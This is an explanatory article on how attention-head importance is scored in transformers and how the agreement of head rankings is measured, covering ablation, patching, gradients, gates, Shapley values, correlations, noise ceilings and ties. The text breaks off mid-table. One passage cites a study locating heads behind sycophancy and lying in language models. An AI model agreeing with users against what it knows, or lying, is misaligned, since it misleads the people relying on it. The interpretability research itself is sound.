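# Do different methods agree on which attention heads are important?

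## What does it mean for an attention head to be important, and how is it scored?

Today's language models are built on a type of neural network called the transformer. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions in a text. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. Some heads matter a lot to a model's performance and others hardly at all. Researchers give each head an importance score, a number meant to reflect how much the model's performance depends on it, and rank the heads by that score.

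Researchers score a head's importance in many ways. They remove the head and measure how much worse the model performs, estimate that effect from derivatives, train a switch for each head and see which switches stay on, apply a formula from game theory, or look only at how sharply the head focuses its attention. These methods measure different quantities, so they need not rank the heads in the same order. Few studies compute all of these scores on one model.

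### From a head's output to the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block computes an update and adds it to the vectors, and then a feed-forward network does the same. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

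An attention block contains several heads, and each head has its own learned matrices. From the vector at each position a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $s$, it compares the query at $s$ with the key at every available position $t$, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and takes the weighted average of the values:

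$$\alpha_{s,t} = \mathrm{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{q_s^\top k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_s = \sum_t \alpha_{s,t}\, v_t$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha$ form the attention pattern, which determines where the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it takes.

The block then lays the outputs of its $H$ heads end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

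$$\text{block output} = [z^{1}; z^{2}; \ldots; z^{H}]\,W_O$$

This product equals a sum with one term per head, and Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) write it that way in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. Each head therefore adds its own term to the residual stream, so it makes sense to speak of deleting one head and leaving the rest. To do this, a researcher has to zero the head's slice before the output projection, because every coordinate of the block's output can contain contributions from all the heads (Huang, 2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*). Code that zeroes a head-sized slice of the finished output removes part of every head's contribution, and Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation.

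### Why researchers rank heads

One reason to score heads is pruning, which means deleting parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Michel and colleagues deleted half of the 144 heads in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and it processed text up to 17.5% faster when it handled many examples at once. The other reason is to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat this as a basic problem of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. They do so because case studies have repeatedly traced complex behaviours to a small part of the model.

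Someone who prunes heads needs the bottom of the ranking to be right but can tolerate errors in the order of the best heads. The top of the ranking matters more to someone looking for the heads behind a behaviour, who needs the top twenty or so and may never look at the rest.

### Removing a head, or replacing its output

The most direct way to score a head is single-head ablation, which means removing only that head and measuring the change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is higher when the model predicts worse.

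$$I_{\text{abl}}(h) = \mathcal{L}(\text{model without } h) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model})$$

A positive value means the head was helping. If higher is better on the measure, the subtraction is reversed. Huang subtracts the ablated model's log-probability of the correct continuation from the intact model's, and Michel and colleagues use accuracy or, for translation, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Removing the head can mean setting its output to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input, and that choice can affect the ranking.

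Ablation measures how much worse the model performs when only this head is removed. The score depends on what remains in the model, so it may be close to zero if a second head can perform the same function. Michel and colleagues call such a head redundant "given the rest of the model".

Activation patching is a narrower method, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies a head's output from one run into the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses a clean prompt that is a number sequence whose steps follow a repeating pattern, and a corrupt prompt that is a flat row of 100s. The experimenters copy one head's output at the last token of the clean run into the corrupt run. If the model's prediction then shifts from 100 towards 100 plus the next step of the pattern, the head carries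 information about the pattern.

Kramár and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, from a reference prompt $x'$ into the clean prompt $x$, and define the effect as

$$I_{\text{patch}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(x \,\big|\, h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)\Big]$$

where the arrow means "with the head's output replaced by its output on $x'$" and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompt pairs. A head that produces the same output on both prompts scores exactly zero, even if the model would fall apart without it. Patching thus measures dependence on whatever distinguishes the prompts, and the choice of prompts is part of the definition of the score.

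In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) apply a variant to Llama-3.1-70B. The model has to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They average a head's output over all clean prompts, insert that average into prompts with a scrambled pattern, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

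Removing heads one at a time is slow. Gradients offer a shortcut, because a single backward pass through the network yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every internal quantity at once. Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which equals 1 in normal operation and 0 when the head is off, and define importance as the expected absolute derivative with respect to the mask:

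$$I_{\text{grad}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$. The second form follows from the chain rule: raising the mask by a small $\varepsilon$ changes the output by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, and so changes the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the inner product of the output and the loss gradient with respect to it. If the loss kept the same slope from $\xi_h = 1$ to $\xi_h = 0$, removing the head would change it by minus the derivative. The score is therefore the average size of a predicted ablation effect, and the prediction's accuracy depends on how close the loss is to linear between those two mask values.

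*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) derived the same product of activation and gradient from a first-order Taylor expansion and used it to prune image classifiers before anyone applied it to attention heads.

Attribution patching applies the straight line to activation patching. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a head has activation $a$ on one input and $a + \delta$ on the other, and $M$ is the output measure. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

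$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient score of Michel and colleagues is attribution patching with the second activation set to zero and the loss as $M$. In this case $\delta = -a$, and they average the absolute value of $\hat\Delta$.

Integrated gradients replace the single slope with an average of slopes along the way from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activation $a$:

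$$\mathrm{IG} = (a-a')\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial M\big(a'+\tfrac{k}{K}(a-a')\big)}{\partial a}$$

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses this method with ten steps and a baseline of zero. In *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), Hao, Dong and colleagues apply it to the attention weights instead of the head's output. They scale a layer's attention weights up from zero in 20 steps to get an attribution for every pair of tokens. A head's importance is its largest attribution in each example, averaged over examples, so one strong connection per example is enough to put a head near the top.

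Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but what it passes back is shares of the prediction. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, adapted it to heads in translation models. They start from the logit (the raw score) of the model's preferred next token and divide it among the units that fed into it, then divide each share again, layer by layer, so that the total stays constant. When a unit $v$ is a weighted sum of units $u$, each $u$ receives the fraction

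$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

A head's relevance is the summed relevance of the units in its output, divided by the total for its layer and averaged over the tokens that the model generates. Versions of the method differ in how they treat attention. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), CP-LRP passes no relevance back through the attention weights, whereas AttnLRP splits it between the weights and the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input in a network with modified non-linear parts, so it is closely related to the gradient score.

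### Gates and Shapley values

All the scores so far start from the complete model and either change one head or use gradients computed on that model. Two other families of methods score heads in combination.

A learned gate is a trainable multiplier between 0 and 1 on a head's output. Voita and colleagues add one gate per head to a trained translation model and continue the training with a penalty on open gates:

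$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

The gates are random variables during training, and the sum is the expected number of heads still in use. In practice, almost every gate ends up fully open or fully closed. One run therefore produces a set of surviving heads, and ranking the heads requires repeating the run with other values of $\lambda$. The encoder's weights also keep changing during the run, so a surviving head can take over the function of a deleted one, as Voita and colleagues observed.

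In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) freeze the model and fit only the gates. A high gate value could mean that the head is useful, or merely that nothing pushed the gate down. To tell these apart, they fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once towards 0 (giving $G^-$). A facilitating head's gate stays high under both pressures, so facilitation is scored as $G^-$. An interfering head makes the model worse at the task, and its gate stays low under both, so interference is scored as $1 - G^+$. An irrelevant head's gate follows the pressure, so irrelevance is scored as $G^+(1-G^-)$.

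The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, treat the heads as the team and the model's accuracy as the winnings. Let $V(A)$ be the accuracy with only the heads in set $A$ switched on, minus the accuracy with none. Imagine adding the heads one at a time in some order. The Shapley value of head $h$ is the improvement at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

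$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{A \in P}\big[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\big]$$

$P$ runs over the orders in which heads can be added, and $A$ is the set of heads already present when $h$ is added. Single-head ablation corresponds to the orders in which $h$ comes last. If two heads perform the same function, each gets credit in the orders where it is added before the other. The formula needs no derivatives, so Held and Yang can use accuracy, whereas a gradient method has to use a smooth loss instead.

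### Reading the attention pattern

The cheapest scores ignore the model's predictions altogether. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For weights $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ over $n$ tokens, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$H(\mathbf{a}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \log a_i$$

Attention entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ tokens get equal shares. Some studies normalise it, usually by dividing by $\log n$, to make inputs of different lengths comparable. Confidence, which Voita and colleagues introduced, is the average of a head's largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol. Low entropy and high confidence both indicate that a head's attention is concentrated.

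Using either measure as an importance score assumes that concentrated heads are the important ones. Neither formula includes the values or the output projection, so neither measures what the head adds to the residual stream. Pinier and colleagues also note that a head has to attend to something even when its output hardly affects the answer, because softmax weights always sum to one.

### What the scores cost on a model with 5,120 heads

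Cost explains much of the variety. The table below counts passes for one batch of prompts on a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B.

| Score | Passes for 5,120 heads | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | 5,120 forward, plus one with the model intact | Signed |
| Activation patching | 5,120 forward, plus one for each of the two prompts | Signed, unless the researcher takes the absolute value |
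| Gradient score | 1 forward, 1 backward | Absolute |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Signed or absolute |
| Integrated gradients, head by head | 5,120 times the number of steps, forward and backward | Signed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward sweep | Signed |
| Learned gates | A short training run | Between 0 and 1 |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^{5120}$ evaluations | Signed |
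| Entropy and confidence | 1 forward | Never negative |

Attribution patching takes less than a thousandth of the compute needed to patch every head, even if a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. This ratio stays the same on larger datasets. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the compute for activation patching grows with the number of examples times the number of components, while the compute for attribution patching grows with the number of examples alone.

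Computing time matters little on a small model. Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a laptop-class processor, and all the experiments together took under four minutes. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta with 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks. Ablating each head on each task would have taken 64,512 evaluations of the model, repeated for each number of worked examples in the prompt. They judged this infeasible and used the gradient score. Pinier and colleagues likewise switched to attribution patching when they extended their work from one model to 17.

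Integrated gradients lose most of their computational advantage when the researcher uses a separate path for each head. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models of eight billion parameters or more. Gates have one trainable number per head and need much less computation. Nam and colleagues fit them in minutes on models of up to eight billion parameters.

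Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute with $2^{5120}$ subsets of heads, a number more than 1,500 digits long. Held and Yang had to approximate them even for a multilingual model with 144 heads. They sample random orders, cut each one short once fewer than half the heads remain, and stop sampling a head as soon as they can be fairly confident that it does no harm. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) covers the 704 heads of TinyLlama, a small open model, with an approximation that considers heads only in pairs. Published Shapley rankings are therefore estimates, and the approximation method can affect them. For example, cutting the orders short gives more weight to cases where most of the network is present.

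### Signs and layers

Two further choices can reorder the heads before anyone compares one method with another.

The ranking of harmful heads, those whose removal improves the model, depends on whether the score keeps the sign of the change in performance. Michel and colleagues ablated each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model. Only eight made a statistically significant difference, and removing half of those improved the translations. The largest gain, 0.24 BLEU, came from removing head 14 of layer 3. That head ranks last of the 96 by damage but fifth by the absolute size of the change.

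Whether to rank heads by signed or absolute scores depends on the purpose. Held and Yang want to find heads that hurt performance in particular languages, so an absolute score is useless to them because it groups helpful and harmful heads together. Molchanov and colleagues wanted to prune an image network while disturbing it as little as possible. They tried both scores and got better accuracy after pruning with absolute values.

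A head's score also depends on whether the absolute value comes before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose patching a head raises the loss by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The absolute value of the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Kramár and colleagues average first when they define the true effect, but take absolute values first in their gradient estimate, to stop positive and negative estimates from cancelling. Pinier and colleagues average the signed estimates, so this head would fall in the middle of their ranking.

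The absolute value is nearly essential to the gradient score. Training adjusts the output projection, which can scale any head's contribution up or down, until small changes no longer reduce the average loss. In a fully trained model, the signed derivative with respect to a head's mask should therefore average roughly zero over the training data, whatever the head does. Molchanov and colleagues make a similar argument for image networks. They add that if the individual values are normally distributed around zero, their mean absolute value is proportional to their standard deviation. On this reading, a head with a high gradient score is one whose effect varies a lot from one example to the next.

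The other choice is normalisation by layer. Raw scores can differ in scale between early and late layers, and Michel and colleagues follow a recommendation by Molchanov and colleagues to divide each score by the root of the summed squares in its layer $\ell$:

$$\hat I_{\ell,h} = \frac{I_{\ell,h}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} I_{\ell,j}^2}}$$

If one layer has two heads that score 8 and 6, and another has two that score 1 and 0.1, the division turns the first pair into 0.8 and 0.6 and the second into roughly 0.995 and 0.1. The order within each layer is unchanged, but the head with a raw score of 1 moves from third place to first, even though no head in its layer matters much. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) gives a similar layer-wise formula, with a plain sum in the denominator, and a global one that divides every score by the total for the whole model,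 which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Voita and colleagues also normalise their relevance scores within each layer, and they rank heads only against others in the same layer. Ablation scores usually aren't normalised this way. When a layer-normalised gradient ranking differs from a raw ablation ranking, the normalisation alone may explain some of the difference.

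## How do you tell whether two rankings of heads agree?

Whether two rankings agree depends on which part of the list matters. Suppose one method scores ten heads 5, 3, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A second method gives the first two heads the same scores but reverses the other eight, so the third head gets 0.01 and the tenth gets 0.08. Both methods find the same two important heads, but they disagree completely about the order of the other eight, whose scores are all tiny.

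### Three correlations

The Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. If $x_h$ and $y_h$ are the two scores of head $h$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_h (x_h-\bar x)(y_h-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_h (x_h-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h (y_h-\bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. In the example it is 0.9997, because the two large scores account for nearly all the variation. When a few heads score far above the rest, the correlation mostly reflects those few.

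The Spearman correlation replaces every score with its rank and then applies the same formula. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_h$ is the difference between the head's two ranks and $N$ is the number of heads. The reversed heads move by 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 places. The squares sum to 168, so $\rho = 1 - 1008/990 = -0.02$. Every position counts equally, and eight negligible heads outweigh two that matter. Pinier and colleagues compare their head scores with Spearman correlations across all the heads of a model. On Llama-3.1-70B, most of such a figure therefore depends on thousands of heads that nobody would look at individually.

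Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of heads. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both lists and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

The example has 45 pairs. The 28 pairs among the reversed heads are in opposite orders and the other 17 agree, so $\tau = -0.24$.

### Measures that favour the top of the list

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked heads that two lists have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists. For two lists of length $k$ that share $s$ heads, it equals $s/(2k-s)$, so it is lower than the overlap unless the lists are identical or share no heads. If they share half their heads, the Jaccard index is 0.33. Both measures ignore the order within the top $k$ and all heads ranked below it.

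Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. It averages the top-$d$ overlap $A_d$ over all depths $d$, with weights that shrink as the depth grows. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

The parameter $p$, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places, and a large $p$ spreads it further down the ranking. Head rankings are finite, so the values below are computed only to depth ten and rescaled to keep 1 as the maximum.

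| Measure | Value in the ten-head example | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.9997 | Similar scores for the heads with extreme values |
| Spearman | −0.02 | Similar positions for all heads |
| Kendall | −0.24 | Pairs of heads in the same order |
| Top-2 overlap and Jaccard index | 100% and 1.00 | The same two heads at the top |
| Top-5 overlap and Jaccard index | 40% and 0.25 | The same five heads at the top |
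| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.89 | Shared heads, above all in the first few places |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.72 | Shared heads, with more weight further down |

All of these numbers are correct. Someone looking for the heads behind a behaviour would be satisfied with the match. Someone pruning four heads would get two lists with no head in common, but might not care. If the first method's scores were true and the damage simply added up, pruning the second method's four heads would do 0.26 of damage instead of 0.10, compared with 5 for removing the top head alone.

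Real rankings show similar spreads. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) used a gradient score to rank heads in three small language models and in the instruction-tuned version of each. They compared models rather than methods, but applied several measures to the same rankings. The Jaccard index for the top ten heads was 0.67 to 0.82, rank-biased overlap 0.72 to 0.80, Kendall 0.64 to 0.75 and Spearman 0.82 to 0.91. The Spearman figures use absolute scores; with signed scores, the range is 0.65 to 0.84. The cut-off also affects the result, as the Jaccard index for connections between components in the Qwen pair fell from 0.67 for the top ten to 0.39 for the top 50.

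Two rankings can also show the opposite of the ten-head pattern, agreeing overall but not near the top. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by how closely they are related through their weights, not by importance. Two such measures had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure.

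Part of that drop comes from the selection. A pair that qualifies on only one measure ranks high on one list and lower on the other, which reduces the correlation. Two top-k lists with no member in common, each in random order, would have an average Spearman correlation of about −0.75 over their combined members. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for a correlation computed this way. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) computes its correlation this way when it compares head rankings for images and text.

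### How much agreement chance produces

Two random lists of $k$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share $k^2/N$ heads on average, because each head on the first list has a $k/N$ chance of being on the second. For $k = 20$, this is 2.8 heads in GPT-2 small and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-70B. Sharing three heads is therefore about what chance would produce in GPT-2 small, but almost 40 times the chance level in Llama-3.1-70B.

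The exact hypergeometric test gives the probability of sharing at least $s$ heads by luck:

$$P(X \ge s) = \sum_{x=s}^{k} \frac{\binom{k}{x}\binom{N-k}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The denominator counts every possible second list, and each numerator counts those with exactly $x$ heads from the first. In GPT-2 small, two random top-20 lists share five or more heads about 12% of the time and six or more about 4% of the time. In Llama-3.1-70B they share two or more only 0.3% of the time, so two shared heads would be statistically significant even though the lists disagree on the other 18. A low p-value therefore means that the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't measure how strongly the lists agree.

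The p-value can also change a lot with the cut-off. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) takes four heads identified by ablation in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and counts how many rank near the top of 192 heads on a text-copying score. One of the four is in the top 15, which gives a p-value of 0.28, but all four are in the top 31, which gives 0.0006. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports only the best one will overstate the evidence. To correct for this, the paper shuffles the scores 10,000 times and each time repeats the search over three cut-offs and three kinds of score, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.013.

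For two unrelated rankings without ties, the Spearman correlation averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of heads. The standard deviation is 0.23 for 20 heads, 0.08 for 144, and 0.014 for 5,120. A correlation of 0.4 on a shortlist of 20 could therefore easily be luck. On the largest model, with 5,120 heads, even a correlation of 0.05 would be clearly different from zero, but it would be too weak to be useful in practice.

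### The noise ceiling

Researchers compute head scores on a limited sample of text, and another sample would give a somewhat different ranking. If a method's own rankings barely agree across samples, we shouldn't expect another method's ranking to agree closely with them. Neuroscientists call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it for models that predict brain activity, where even a perfect model gets an imperfect score because the recordings are noisy.

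The usual estimate splits the data into two halves, scores the heads on each and correlates the results. Each half is noisier than the full sample, so the Spearman–Brown formula turns the split-half correlation $r_{1/2}$ into an estimate of the reliability $R$ of the full sample:

$$R = \frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1+r_{1/2}}, \qquad r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

The second formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses to compare language models, gives how much noise lowers the correlation between two methods with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, two methods that would agree perfectly without noise will show a correlation of only 0.63. The formula assumes that the methods' errors are independent. Scores computed on the same prompts can share errors, which may raise their observed correlation above this limit.

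Noise can put a low ceiling on the correlation between two rankings. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from each head's output, a smaller change than removing the head, and measured the effect on the loss. With 64 short documents in each half, the split-half Spearman correlation was 0.80 for GPT-2 small, but 0.42 and 0.53 for two models from the open Pythia family. A statistic they read directly from the head's output and value vectors had a reliability above 0.99 in all three models, so nearly all the noise was in the intervention. On the smaller Pythia model, the statistic and the effect correlated at 0.15. Correcting for noise raised this only to 0.23, even though the correction used the reliability of half the data and so was probably too generous, which means noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

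Sampling noise also puts a ceiling on how much two top-k lists can overlap. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, by how much attention they pay to the relevant part of an image. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Rankings that measured attention from different token positions, such as the question and the last token of the prompt, shared a median of 49. The definition of the score therefore affected the list far more than sampling noise did.

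The top of a ranking can be much more stable than the rest. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) split data from 94 patients in half 200 times and ranked 1,600 heads on each half. The median overlap between the top-8 lists was all 8 heads, and the top-40 lists shared 36 or 37. The Spearman correlation over all the heads ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 and was lowest for a ranking whose tail was mostly noise. Comparing a single method with itself can therefore produce a milder version of the ten-head example.

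Retraining adds another source of variation. In *Picking the Underused Heads*, Liu and Chen (2023) trained BART-large to summarise dialogues, using three combinations of random seed and learning rate, and computed gradient scores for each. The maps of head importance differed, though some heads scored consistently high or low within their layers. The paper shows the maps but does not give a correlation between them, so the size of the differences is unknown. Liu and Chen averaged the three maps before choosing heads.

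The heads that matter most also don't necessarily reappear after retraining. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds that, within a layer, a head's stability across retrained copies correlates only weakly and noisily with the damage from ablating it. It also finds that unstable heads matter more in later layers.

Two methods can't be expected to agree with each other more closely than one method agrees with itself when it is repeated. The repeat should use a model trained from a different seed if the two methods score separately trained models, and new data if they both score the same frozen model.

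### Ties

Some methods produce many ties, giving the same score to different heads. Accuracy on 200 test questions can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so removing any one of many heads may change it by the same amount. Learned gates also produce ties because they often end up fully open or fully closed.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how badly the way ties are broken can distort a comparison. They trained small transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of a logical proof, and compared an ordinary version with one in which three quarters of the weights are zero. Each head's score was the number of selected connections that pass through it, and many heads had the same score. When Sheng and Fu broke ties by the heads' position in the model, the top-ten lists of the two versions had a Jaccard index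 of 0.67 on examples that both versions solved. When they broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were the same. On examples that the models nearly solved, it fell from 0.55 to 0.03.

When the same heads tie in both rankings, a fixed tie-breaking rule puts the same ones in both lists, so the apparent agreement comes from how the heads are numbered. Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads by mean ablation and by activation patching. With either score, the average Jaccard index between the two versions was 0.006, which amounts to one shared head across nine tasks.

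The random baseline did not reveal the problem because it left out the tie-breaking rule. Drawing top-ten lists at random from only the 31 heads that had appeared on any list gave a chance Jaccard index of 0.20, well below the observed 0.67. Drawing from all 1,024 heads gives about 0.005, but that baseline also leaves out the rule.

Corsi and Urbano point out that random tie-breaking removes the false agreement but adds noise. They recommend a measure that averages over all ways of breaking the ties if one ranking is the reference, and one that corrects for the information lost to ties if neither is. The $\tau_b$ version of Kendall's measure makes this correction by replacing the denominator of $\tau$ with $\sqrt{(P-T_x)(P-T_y)}$, where $P$ is the number of pairs and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of tied pairs on each list. For the Spearman correlation, the standard solution is to give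 tied heads the average of the ranks they occupy.

### A shared layer trend

Two methods can also agree on which layers matter without agreeing on the heads inside them. Suppose both methods rank all the heads in GPT-2 small by layer, with later layers higher, and each independently orders the 12 heads within a layer at random. The Spearman correlation would be 0.99 and the top-12 overlap would be 100%, but neither ranking would help predict which head in a given layer the other method ranks highest.

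One remedy is a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that the layer number predicts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses it for scores of whole layers and reports a correlation of 0.51 after the adjustment. The usual version removes only a straight-line trend, so it would leave some of the layer effect if importance peaked in the middle layers. Ranking the heads separately within each layer removes a trend of any shape.

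To test whether two top-k lists overlap only because they draw on the same layers, researchers can shuffle the heads within each layer, keeping the number each list takes from each layer fixed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies this test to lists of heads for two tasks, sycophancy and lying. In Llama-3.1-70B, the lists shared 57 of 72 heads, about 56 times the number expected from random draws across the whole model. The overlap remained significant under the within-layer shuffle in all eight models tested, so the layers alone do not explain it.

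Sheng and Fu compared two kinds of score on the same model without such a control. For each of nine tasks, they counted how many of the ten heads with the most connections were also among the 100 with the largest ablation effects. Across all tasks, 31 of 90 were in the ordinary model and 46 of 90 in the sparse one, against 8.8 expected by chance. But the chance figure assumes heads are drawn at random from the whole model, and the heads with the most connections cluster in particular layers, so some of the excess may reflect agreement about which layers matter.

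## Do different ways of removing a head give the same ranking?

Researchers often check other importance scores against ablation, because it changes the model and measures the result, while an attention pattern may only correlate with the result. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, consider head ablation the strongest method available for validating explanations of how a model works. They argue that if removing a head lowers performance, the head must have been contributing. But something has to replace the head's output, and the replacement can itself lower performance.

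### What goes in the head's place

A head's output on a prompt $x$ can be split into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance. Like activation patching, mean ablation gives a score of zero to a head that writes the same vector on every prompt.

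That score is suitable for finding heads that carry information about the prompt. It can mislead someone who wants to delete heads, because deleting a head also removes the constant part of its output unless they add that part back to the layer's bias.

Zero ablation can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Later layers were trained on a residual stream that always includes the head's contribution. If that contribution has a large constant part, zeroing it shifts the input to every later layer, and components unrelated to the head's function may stop working properly. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers consider zero ablation the more aggressive method. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more of its components to perform well when the rest were zeroed.

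The other replacements have problems too. The average of many outputs may be a vector that the head never produces. Resample ablation inserts the head's real output from another random prompt, but this can conflict with what the rest of the model has computed from the current prompt.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses "deletion" for the loss of the head's information and "spoofing" for the effect of inserting misleading information. Suppose a classifier sees only two inputs, which have different correct answers, and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

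To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \,|\, h \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and the loss measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from it. Li and Janson find the best constant replacement, $a^*$, by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower score, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average. They therefore attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing.

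### Six variants on one task

Li and Janson compared six ablation variants on GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that appears only once. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with the output it produces when the same sentence has different names. They consider it the best of the earlier methods because the two sentences share nearly all their tokens, so the replacement fits its surroundings.

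| Variant | What replaces the output | Mean score | Optimal score as a share of this score (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
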